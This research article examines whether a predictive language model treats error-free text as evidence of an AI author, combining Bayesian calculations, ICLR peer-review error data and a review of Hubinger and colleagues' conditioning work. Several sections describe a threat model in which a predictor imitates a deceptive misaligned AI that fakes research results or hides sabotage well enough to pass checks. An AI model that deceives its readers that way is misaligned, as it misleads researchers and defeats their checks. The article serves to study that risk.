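# Whether error-free text signals an AI author to a predictive language model

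## What is a text predictor, and why does it matter who it thinks wrote the text?

A text predictor is a computer program that estimates which words are most likely to come next after a given piece of text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as text predictors. They learn from documents by many different writers, and a good predictor needs some estimate of who is writing, because a physicist and a conspiracy theorist would finish the same sentence differently. In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers argued that this estimate could become dangerous. If someone asks a predictor for work so good that hardly any human could have produced it, they reasoned, the most likely author may be an AI. The predictor would then write what that AI would write, and the AI might have bad aims. A narrower worry is that a request for error-free work could have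 the same effect, because human experts make mistakes.

### Predicting the next word

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, giving the conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Developers start with an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. To produce new text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why training on such a simple task produces a capable system. To predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28, for instance, a model needs a method for multiplication. A model with only this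 training is called a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

A predictor is a model that estimates what text would most likely appear, given the text so far. People steer it by conditioning, which means supplying text or other evidence, usually in a prompt, so that the model predicts what would follow if that evidence were real.

The likeliest continuation of a text is often not the best one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an early example from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Even when told to write correct code, Codex produced more bugs after a prompt with subtle bugs than after high-quality code, so it was capable of better work. The researchers thought unfamiliar input was only a minor factor, because they had chosen everyday bugs, such as a count that is off by one, and the training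 data already contained plenty of poor code. A natural explanation is that Codex was predicting the likeliest continuation, since a program that starts out sloppy probably has a sloppy programmer, who will probably go on that way.

### Inferring the author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave an early and clear statement of the idea that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that those inferences shape what it writes. In one of the paper's examples, a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text describes Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. When the text says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and adds that this is incorrect.

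Pat is a character in the text, but the same reasoning applies to the unseen writer. Suppose a document opens by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly any training documents make this claim, so to continue the text plausibly, a model has to estimate what else someone who believes it would believe.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the last believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and no label showing the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. A simple linear classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. The network's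 state also affected its output. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type.

Inferring the author is easy when there are three types with fixed beliefs, and Andreas warned that real models infer such things less cleanly. Andreas also describes an older experiment, closer to ordinary text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, although the network was never given star ratings. Setting that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

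Author inference is the predictor's estimate of what kind of author wrote a text. The model need not put this estimate into words. Saying that a model "thinks" a human wrote something is shorthand for saying that its estimate favors a human author.

### From excellent work to a misaligned author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could get valuable work, above all AI safety research, out of a powerful predictor without coming to harm. The argument that follows is about such predictors and is not a finding about current products, which post-training has shaped into assistants with characters of their own.

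Hubinger and colleagues compared a predictor's training data to the view from a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into text on the internet, and some of that text into training data. A user can condition the model only on things such a camera could show. They call this an observation conditional, to distinguish it from conditioning on the truth. For example, a user can easily put the words "New York Times" above an article, but it is much harder to give the model the fact that the newspaper published it.

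The predictor works backwards from an observation to whatever could have produced it. For example, if someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Which explanation the predictor infers depends on what it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a predictor that observes that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little background, the model might infer that he returned home to family. With the added information that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake might be the better guess. They offer this backward inference as a way to think about predictors, and leave open what computation inside a model corresponds to it.

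The way to get better work from a text predictor is to describe circumstances in which better work would appear. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The model began by explaining that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what such a document would contain. When they added to the title that this was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction saying that the report would present a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of a document that makes big claims.

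Exceptional work is improbable, so it suggests an unusual source. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but in 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A predictor given the same moves should therefore infer a different kind of player depending on the date. As AI improves, the same shift should reach other kinds of work. AI text also makes up a growing share of what is online, which raises the prior probability that a given text has an AI author.

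Hubinger and colleagues thought they could already see signs of a model inferring who wrote a text. Set to always pick the most probable token, a GPT-3.5 model called text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article on the future of AI, with a paragraph on lost jobs and another on nefarious uses. Asked at the end to complete a line stating who wrote the article, it answered "an AI writer". They cautioned that OpenAI had already trained this model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. The same prompt also gave different output when they tried it again later. When they put the line about the author directly under the title instead, the model filled in "Sophia". This fits the idea that the article's text changed the model's estimate of the author, but they noted that ending an article with such a line may itself be typical of AI authors. There is also no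 human-written article for comparison. The transcript shows what author inference could look like, but it is weak evidence for anything more.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted that predicting well-aligned AIs should be fine. They feared a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers never intended, that conceals those aims. If a user conditions a model on a full solution to alignment appearing one year from now, a good predictor has to weigh two unlikely explanations, that human researchers found the solution or that a deceptive AI published a fake one to manipulate its readers. The deceptive AI can be a plausible author even if the training data contains no text by such an AI.

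A predictor will assign some probability to a capable, deceptive AI already existing. Such an AI could fake almost any evidence the user asks for, so its probability hardly falls as the request gets stranger, while the probability of an honest human source keeps falling. Once the requested observation is less probable than the existence of the deceptive AI, the predictor will expect the AI to be the author. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that, without some remedy, conditioning a predictor is safe only if misaligned AIs were unlikely in the first place, in which case there was less to worry about anyway.

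### Why a weak predictor could still do harm

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a modest predictor could be harmful even though it could not write what a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would write. They asked the reader to imagine a human safety researcher who tries as hard as possible to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. The researcher would be no cleverer than before, but taking their advice would still be very unwise. The imitation requires only an understanding that such AIs could exist and might try dangerous things, which ordinary people have. An honest author of limited ability makes errors wherever that ability runs out, whereas someone imitating a saboteur tries to put errors where readers will not look.

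None of this requires the predictor to have aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for safe AI based on the same distinction between predicting an agent and being one.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) restated the core of the argument. A commenter objected that training data contain no meaningful quantity of text by misaligned superintelligences, so a model's guesses at one would more likely be incoherent and smart-sounding than superintelligent, and people would be able to spot the bad behaviour. Hubinger conceded that getting a literal prediction of a future superintelligence would take a lot of optimisation, but expected developers to apply a lot. Hubinger also maintained that conditioning on greater capability changes which characters are plausible, and that the misaligned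 ones among them become more worrying. The objection has force against the most extreme version of the argument, but much less against the simpler inference that some AI wrote an excellent text, because the web holds plenty of text by AI systems of ordinary ability.

### Asking only for what humans could produce

Hubinger and colleagues considered several ways to keep a model from predicting that an AI wrote the text. For example, a user might describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or developers might filter AI text out of the training data. The researchers found problems with each approach. A filter has to remove all AI text, because any that remains will teach the model that AI authors are possible.

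The most direct proposal was to request only what humans would plausibly produce and the model could already do. According to this proposal, a request made without careful conditioning might stop being safe as soon as it goes beyond what a median human would do. Careful conditioning could perhaps raise the limit to the best that any conceivable human or group of humans could manage, which the proposal roughly equates with what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in about five years. If a request goes beyond that, the predictor is almost certain to predict an AI author.

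The human boundary is the level of quality beyond which a predictor rates an AI author as more likely than any human or group of humans. It depends on the predictor's estimates, so it may differ from the real limit of human ability. The boundary can move without any decline in human ability. In chess, it moved between 1990 and 2022 because computers improved.

The chess game and the alignment solution are examples of exceptionally strong work, so they don't settle whether error-free work also lies beyond that boundary. A brilliant paper can have typos, and an ordinary shopping list can have no mistakes. Here, flawless text has no detectable errors in either its surface (spelling, grammar, format and tone) or its substance (facts, reasoning, calculations and code). A text can have errors in one but not the other, as when a valid proof is badly spelled or a cleanly written news report gives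 the wrong date.

The two examples from Hubinger and colleagues differ in whether the evidence for a machine author is in the text's surface or its substance. A list of chess moves has almost no surface, so the evidence that a computer produced it is in the quality of the play. GPT-3.5's article on the future of AI had clean prose and commonplace content that any competent journalist could have written, and the model still attributed it to an AI. If a clean surface is enough to shift the model's estimate, it may also attribute much ordinary edited human writing to an AI. If only substance counts, the strength of error-free text as evidence of an AI author depends on how often human experts get everything right, which they often do on short tasks.

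## How much does an absence of errors reveal about the author?

An error-free text points to an AI author only to the extent that AI systems produce such texts more often than people do. It also matters how often AI writes that kind of text in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. Write P(AI) for the probability that an AI wrote a text before anyone has examined it, and P(AI | clean) for the probability once the text turns out to have no errors. Then

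P(AI | clean) = P(AI) × P(clean | AI) / P(clean)

and the same holds with "human" in place of "AI". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(clean) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(AI | clean) / P(human | clean) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(clean | AI) / P(clean | human)]

The probability that AI wrote an error-free text depends on the base rate, which is the share of texts of this kind that AI wrote, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an AI text is to be error-free than a human one. If AI wrote 10% of the texts, the odds start at 1 to 9. If AI texts are error-free three times as often as human ones, the odds for an error-free text become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Training pushes a language model's predictions towards agreement with this calculation, though the model need not perform it internally.

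### If errors fell at random

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, counted writing errors in peer reviews from ICLR, a large AI research conference that publishes its reviews of submitted papers. Spell-checkers raised too many false alarms over mathematical notation, so they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to list the errors in each review. The rate fell from 7.79 errors per 1,000 words in 2017 to 5.54 in 2024. They told the model to count typos, misspellings and obvious mistakes with plurals, and to ignore other grammar, punctuation, word choice and mathematics, so the rate doesn't measure whether reviewers understood the papers.

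If each word independently has a 0.00554 chance of containing an error, a 500-word review will have no errors with probability 0.99446⁵⁰⁰, or about 6%. For a text of L thousand words with r errors per thousand words on average, this probability is very nearly e^(−rL), where rL is the expected number of errors.

If the AI makes 0.1 errors per 1,000 words, a rate assumed for this example, about 95% of its 500-word texts would be error-free, compared with 6% of the human ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 15. If 10% of the texts are by AI, finding no errors in a text raises the odds of an AI author from 1:9 to 15:9, and the probability from 10% to 63%.

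In this model, the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with length. It is e^((r_human − r_AI)L), so each additional thousand error-free words multiplies it by about 230. At 100 words the ratio is only 1.7, which would raise a 10% base rate of AI authorship to 16%. At 2,000 words, or a few pages, it is about 53,000, which would raise the same 10% to 99.98%.

### Careful writers and short reviews

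Real reviews are error-free far more often than 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues found no errors in 31.4% of the reviews from 2023 and 37.8% of those from 2024. The 2023 figure is the better guide to human writing because those reviews were due before the release of ChatGPT (Gusev, 2026, *Twice-Told Critiques*). Replacing the 6% with 31.4% cuts the likelihood ratio at 500 words from 15 to about 3. With a 10% base rate, the probability of an AI author is then about 25% instead of 63%.

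A wrong estimate of review length does not explain the gap. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) gives average ICLR review lengths of 484 words in 2021 and 511 in 2022. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) gives averages of 562 word tokens for 2023 and 499 for 2024. Its counts for 2021 and 2022 are about 17% higher than the 2025 paper's, probably because they include punctuation marks, so the average review in 2023 had perhaps 480 words. The error rate was falling throughout the period and must have been above 5.54 in 2023. At that rate or higher, random errors would leave at most 7% of 480-word reviews error-free.

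The 5.54 is probably too low for human writers, because the 2024 reviews include some AI text. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 4,887 of 28,028 reviews in 2024, up from 176 of 18,575 in 2023. MELD, the detector Gusev relied on most, flagged 6% of the 2024 reviews. Depending on which detector is right, the human rate would be nearer 6 or 7 errors per 1,000 words, and the formula would predict even fewer clean reviews. AI text could also explain why the share of clean reviews grew between the two years. If human reviewers wrote as before and 95% of AI reviews were clean, an AI share of 10% would raise the clean share from 31.4% to 37.8%. Kim and colleagues called the trend only very soft evidence of AI use, since reviewers may have used more spell-checking tools.

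The formula goes wrong because it applies one average rate to everybody. Differences in length could explain part of the discrepancy. If half of all reviews have 200 words and half have 800, the average is still 500, but random errors at 5.54 per 1,000 words would leave 17% clean instead of 6%, nearly all of them short. Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written ICLR reviews with the rest over the range of lengths common to both groups, which was 261 to 672 words after they cut off the extremes. Even at 261 words, an average writer would produce a clean review only 24% of the time.

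The rest must come from differences between writers and from errors that cluster. A reviewer who doesn't know how to spell a technical term will misspell it every time, which raises the average error rate without adding errors to other reviews. Another reviewer runs the whole text through a spell-checker. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) reports that people writing relationship advice made 7.7 spelling mistakes per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5. If errors occurred at random at that average rate, the standard deviation would be about 8.8 for 100-word texts and smaller for longer ones.

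A simple model with two kinds of writer fits the ICLR figures. Suppose 35% of reviewers are careful and make 0.3 errors per 1,000 words, while the other 65% make 8.36. The average is still 5.54, but now 31% of 500-word reviews have no errors. These two rates are invented to match the data, and other mixtures would match it too. The model is useful for seeing the effect on longer texts.

| Human writers | Length | Clean human texts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an AI author, from a 10% base rate |
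| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All make 5.54 errors per 1,000 words | 500 words | 6% | 15 | 63% |
| All make 5.54 errors per 1,000 words | 2,000 words | 0.0015% | 53,000 | 99.98% |
| 35% careful, 65% careless | 500 words | 31% | 3.1 | 25% |
| 35% careful, 65% careless | 2,000 words | 19% | 4.3 | 32% |

An error-free text of 2,000 words almost certainly comes from a careful human or an AI, not a careless writer. More error-free words do little to separate the two remaining possibilities. A predictor's millions of training documents will include work by both careful and careless writers, and a good predictor should behave more like the bottom half of the table than the top.

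These figures rely on error counts by Gemini, an AI model, which will have missed some errors and imagined others. Imagined errors make the share of clean reviews look too small, so correcting for them would further weaken the evidence for an AI author. Missed errors have the opposite effect. If a third of the reviews counted as clean contained an error that Gemini missed, the true share would be 21%, the likelihood ratio at 500 words would be about 4.5, and the probability of an AI author would be 34%, which is higher than 25% but still well below 63%.

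With a likelihood ratio this small, the probability that an AI wrote an error-free text depends mostly on the base rate. Gusev's two detectors flag 17% and 63% of ICLR's 2027 reviews. If those are the base rates, a ratio of 3 gives probabilities of 38% and 84%, respectively.

Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, found a much sharper difference between human and AI text. They collected 500 human news texts and 500 human stories, each at least 300 words long, generated AI counterparts, and had a language model correct the grammar of all the texts. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits and AI texts 0 to 10, often close to none. If texts were scored by how little the correction changed them, the AI text in a pair with one of each kind would score as cleaner about 98.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the study of relationship advice, the comparable figure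 for spelling mistakes alone was about 70%. Longer texts were generally easier to tell apart, as the simple formula would predict.

Part of the contrast comes from what counts as an error. Ten or more edits in a short news article is many times the rate in ICLR reviews, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that a language model also tends to "correct" informal grammar and personal style. The result is still relevant, because a predictor's standard for correct prose may be just as strict. If so, text that meets it could be much rarer among humans than 31%. But the researchers excluded human writing that a language model had already corrected, on the grounds that it is not strictly human, so their 98.6% does not cover such text. A great deal of very clean human writing may now be of this kind.

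### When too many witnesses agree

Treating every clean sentence as separate evidence is a mistake with a close parallel in court. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when many observations agree and there is a small chance that something hidden made them agree. Its main example is a police line-up in which many witnesses pick out the same suspect.

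The accuracy figures come from earlier experiments with staged crimes. When the culprit was in the line-up, witnesses identified him 52% of the time. When he was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody. Dividing that equally among the six people in the line-up gives an innocent suspect a 13.3% chance of being picked. The calculation starts with even odds that the suspect is guilty. If the witnesses are independent, each identification multiplies those odds by 3.9, and ten in a row raise them to about 800,000 to 1.

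The police might have run the line-up badly, perhaps because only the suspect matched the description. Gunn and colleagues assumed that in such a line-up each witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the chance of a bad line-up is 1%, Bayes' rule with their numbers gives a 79% probability of guilt after one identification and 94% after three. The probability then falls to 88% after five and 59% after ten. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect.

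Ten identifications out of ten are extremely unlikely in a fair line-up. Even with a guilty suspect, this would happen about once in 700 tries, because individual witnesses are unreliable. In a biased line-up, it would happen about once in three. Only 1% of line-ups are biased, but after ten identifications the chance that this was one of them rises to 83%, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. If bias is much rarer, confidence in guilt still falls, but only after more identifications. With one biased line-up in 10,000, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all of its judges had voted to condemn.

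A copy editor, a spell-checker or a careful writer can make every sentence in a text error-free, so each additional clean sentence is weaker evidence of an AI author than it seems. Someone who forgets about editors will be far too confident after a few clean pages, just as a jury that forgets line-ups can be biased will be too confident when all the witnesses agree.

The parallel with line-ups isn't exact. A biased line-up is equally likely for guilty and innocent suspects, so as more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt eventually returns to where it started. Careful editing makes a human text look like an AI text, so it instead limits how strongly an absence of errors can point to an AI author. If carefully edited human writing is exactly as clean as AI writing, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of human texts edited that carefully. If that share is 35%,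 the limit is 2.9, however long the text is.

If careful humans and AI still differ in how often they make errors, the difference will eventually show, but slowly. Gunn and colleagues describe the same pattern in a laboratory test of clay, used to tell whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. Some potters added the substance the test detects, which makes the test unreliable for their pots. If it is still slightly informative for those pots, confidence in a British origin first rises, then falls as contamination becomes the more likely explanation, and finally rises again as many weak results add up. In the model with two kinds of writer, careful humans make 0.3 errors per 1,000 words and the AI makes 0.1. The likelihood ratio rises only from 3.1 at 500 words to about 21 at 10,000 words.

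### AI text has errors of its own

The calculation so far assumes that the AI makes one slip in 10,000 words. Assuming it makes none would hardly change the result. If 31.4% of human texts are clean, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.314, or about 3.2. With a 10% base rate, the probability of an AI author would then be 26% instead of 25%.

Assuming a less accurate AI changes the result more. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, the language models made 1.2 spelling mistakes per 1,000 words, twelve times the assumed rate. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer. At that rate, only 55% of an AI's 500-word texts would be error-free, the likelihood ratio would be 1.7, and the probability of an AI author would be just 16%.

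Combining that rate with the two kinds of human writer gives a curve like the one for the line-up. A clean text favours an AI most strongly at around 350 words, with a ratio of 1.9. Beyond about 1,200 words it starts to favour a human, because careful people make fewer errors than the AI in this case. At 2,000 words, 19% of human texts would be clean but only 9% of AI texts, so a clean text would lower the probability of an AI author from a 10% base rate to 5%. This pattern is unlikely to hold for spelling in today's best models, but it could easily hold for any kind of error that AI systems make more often than a careful expert does.

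The AI's error rate matters even more when a text contains a mistake, and it mostly determines how much the mistake reveals. If an AI makes 0.1 errors per 1,000 words, a 500-word text with at least one error is 14 times more likely to come from a human than from an AI. If it makes 1.2, the text is only 1.5 times more likely to come from a human. How much a clean text reveals depends mostly on how often people write without errors.

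Errors of substance need their own figures, both for AI and for human experts, whose published papers also contain them. AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they still sometimes fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, which involved tasks like counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and following an instruction exactly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. One of the weaker models scored 19%.

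A long document resembles the repeated test more than the single try, because one wrong step anywhere is enough to make it flawed. If an AI got 97% of its steps right and its mistakes were independent, it would complete a 20-step argument without error only 54% of the time. Clustered mistakes would raise that figure, as they do for human typos. The 97% is also too pessimistic for ordinary written work. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, and 73% of the wrong answers in the final results involved visual perception, which most documents don't require.

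How strongly error-free text suggests an AI author depends on the error rate the predictor expects from an AI, which it learns from the AI text in its training data. Some of that text comes from older and cheaper models, so a predictor could expect more mistakes from an AI than the best current systems make. It would then treat a long, flawless argument as weaker evidence of an AI author than it really is.

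## Does the request itself point to an AI author?

People can get error-free text from a predictive model in several ways, some of which are much stronger evidence of an AI author than others. A user can mention quality in the prompt, supply a clean passage to continue, or leave the prompt unchanged and select from the outputs. Developers can also change the model itself.

| Way of asking | Example | Effect on the predicted author |
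| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | A title ending in "fully checked, no errors" | Small, because people also write this above flawed work |
| Instruction | "Write a report without errors" | Can point to an AI because it looks like a chatbot prompt |
| Clean opening | Two flawless pages for the model to continue | Grows with length, but slowly |
| Selection | Draw 100 samples and keep a clean one | Can be large, even if the prompt never mentions quality |
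| Low temperature | Always pick the likeliest next word | None at first, though the output may come to resemble AI text |
| Training | Reward the model for correct answers | In theory, much the same as selection |

### Claims of quality

A prompt that describes a text as error-free is evidence only that somebody made the claim. Suppose human and AI writers both make this claim about 20% of their clean texts and 10% of their flawed ones. If 31% of human texts and 95% of AI texts are clean, as in the earlier example of 500-word reviews, the claim will accompany 13.1% of human texts and 19.5% of AI texts, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With a 10% base rate, the claim raises the probability of an AI author to 14%, compared with 25% for a text that really is clean.

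Stronger praise in a prompt can be less believable. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on how language models treat the characters in their prompts, gives the example of Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000, unlimited computing power and perfect honesty. A model that treats this description as true will have Jane answer correctly, but such people appear mostly in fiction and jokes. Hubinger and colleagues saw the same problem with the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit an April Fools' post as well as a real book. They suggested adding evidence, such as detailed technical reviews and news coverage from reliable outlets. But if a model accepts all this evidence, an AI becomes a more plausible author, since few others could have written such a book. A claim of quality alone does little to suggest an AI author, largely because it is unconvincing.

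Labels can have more effect if they were reliable in the training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained one small base model in the ordinary way and another with each document's web address above it for the first 90% of training. They then put invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, above test questions. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary model and from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses. The choice of address made a larger difference on common-sense questions without worked examples, where the model trained with addresses scored 60.9% under the address of a trivia site and 53.6% under that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A Wikipedia address made both models' writing less toxic, so addresses can also affect a model trained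 in the ordinary way.

### Instructions that look like chatbot prompts

Teachers and editors ask for error-free writing, and so do chatbot users. On the web, the text that follows a chatbot prompt is usually the chatbot's answer. Such an instruction can therefore raise the base rate of AI authorship before the model writes any of the report. If, hypothetically, half of the documents containing the instruction are chatbot transcripts, the base rate is 50% instead of 10%. An error-free 500-word answer would then raise the probability of an AI author to 75%.

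This effect comes from the wording of the request, not the standard of work requested. "Write this report with a few typos" looks as much like a chatbot prompt as a request for error-free text does. The opening of an unfinished report with a human byline doesn't look like a chatbot prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues discussed a more general version of the problem. If a prompt describes something very improbable, a predictor may predict as if somebody wrote it to extract a prediction, especially if its training data contains prompts and their outputs. It might then continue with a longer prompt, or with the next entry in a database of prompts. They called this a minor challenge, since a model that behaves this way is of little use and developers would have to fix it anyway.

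One possible fix is to disguise the prompt, perhaps with a second model that screens out anything artificial. Hubinger and colleagues doubted this would work, because some things are easier to check than to fake. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has found its prime factors, but a computer can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, so a prompt with fake factors is easy to detect. They had more hope for a model that recognises that the text is a prompt and still predicts what would follow if it were real.

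Even such a model could expect an AI author after an instruction, because real chatbot transcripts also begin with instructions. But that author would probably be an ordinary assistant, which is much less worrying than a deceptive AI faking a breakthrough.

Instructions can improve a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts ending with "You are a world-class essayist", or the equivalent for another task, with prompts that said "skilled" instead. The "world-class" version won 61.2% of the judged comparisons, with rates from 54.4% for translations to 74.4% for essays. Direct appeals for more effort also helped in all four tasks. The models may have been predicting a better human writer, or they may have learned how an assistant should respond to such prompts, and the win rates fit both explanations.

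### A clean opening, including the model's own

A user can also supply a few error-free pages and ask the model to continue them. The model can then base its prediction on the pages themselves rather than on a claim about them.

Base models tend to match the standard of spelling in a prompt. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split correctly spelled questions into unusual tokens, in some cases single letters. They concluded that the models treated the unusual tokens as misspellings. Base models misspelled words in their answers, and one replied to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". Post-trained models answered fluently. Most of the difference came from the stage of post-training in which models learn from pairs of instructions and answers, presented as separate turns in a conversation.

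Mistakes of substance can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored each new step against the total just before it, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next step wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as they added more errors. Even after an error-free record, it was lower than at the first turn, because long inputs also reduce accuracy. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

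Sinha and colleagues suggested that the models learned in training to continue whatever pattern came before. A model would produce this result if it inferred a careless author, or if it copied the pattern of mistakes without representing an author at all.

Evidence of an AI author builds up slowly as an opening continues without errors. In the earlier model with careful and careless human writers, the likelihood ratio was 3.1 after 500 error-free words and only 4.3 after 2,000. The opening's style may be stronger evidence than its lack of errors.

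As the model writes, its own output soon makes up most of the text it is predicting from. For a consistent predictor that samples from its own probabilities, this doesn't raise the estimated probability of an AI author on average. Suppose that estimate starts at 2%. It will rise in some continuations and fall in others, but by the law of total probability, the average over all of them, weighted by their probabilities, remains 2%.

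Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a real model may be better at recognising its own text than at writing text that passes for human. If someone feeds its output back in, it may correctly identify the text as written by a model. Almost any continuation then becomes a good prediction, because whatever the model writes next is by definition what it would write. They were more concerned that the model might go on to predict AI systems in general. They also warned against using one round of predicted research as the starting point for the next, because a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and each round adds to the improbability.

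### Keeping only the clean samples

The average stays at 2% only if the user accepts every continuation. If the user instead draws many samples, checks them and keeps only the clean ones, the selection changes the average of the kept text without affecting how the model writes each sample.

Say the model predicts an AI author in 2% of samples, and that these are clean 90% of the time, while samples with a predicted human author are clean 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 samples, 200 have a predicted AI author, and 180 of those are clean. The other 9,800 have a predicted human author, and 98 are clean. The user keeps 278 samples, of which 180, or about 65%, come from predicted AI authors:

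P(AI | kept) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.018 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.65

The same model wrote all 10,000 samples, and the percentages refer to the authors whose work it was predicting. A prompt that claims a text is clean conditions the model only on that claim. Keeping only the samples that pass the check conditions the output on passing, even if the prompt never mentions quality.

The result depends heavily on how rarely humans write without errors. If 31% of the human samples were clean, as in the short reviews, only about 6% of the kept samples would come from predicted AI authors. The result also depends on how many samples the user is willing to draw. With the original figures, one sample in 36 is clean. A user who draws ten samples, and keeps a flawed one if none is clean, gets a predicted AI author 16% of the time. With 100 samples, this rises to 61%.

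The check can only remove errors that it detects. If some of the predicted AI authors hide sabotage well enough to pass as often as the honest ones, selection increases their share by the same factor of about 32.

Hubinger and colleagues considered taking many samples for another purpose, to divide a long research project into short pieces that the model could predict separately. If each run independently has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, it takes about 1/p runs on average to get the first one, or 50 if p is 2%. The danger doesn't grow with the number of runs if the model is already certain whether deceptive AIs produce such work, because then either every run predicts one or none does.

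They also suggested comparing similar runs and taking a majority vote. If AI authors appear in only 2% of runs, their answers will nearly always lose the vote unless the human authors agree with them. A check for errors, by contrast, can pick out the rare AI text because it is unusually clean.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

Lowering a model's temperature works somewhat like a vote. Temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a program favours the most likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of writers would give the right answer and the other 40% would split evenly among four mistakes. At a temperature of 0.25, the right answer's probability rises from 60% to 99.7%. The output is then more reliable than the typical writer, even if the model is not predicting an AI author.

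Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small models to predict the next move in online games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model sampling at the ordinary temperature of 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, because its moves are an average of everyone's. Lowering the temperature removes blunders that only a few players would make. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions.

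A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues thought this was because these players' moves were less varied, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They stressed that they had shown only that a model can remove errors, and had no evidence that one could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

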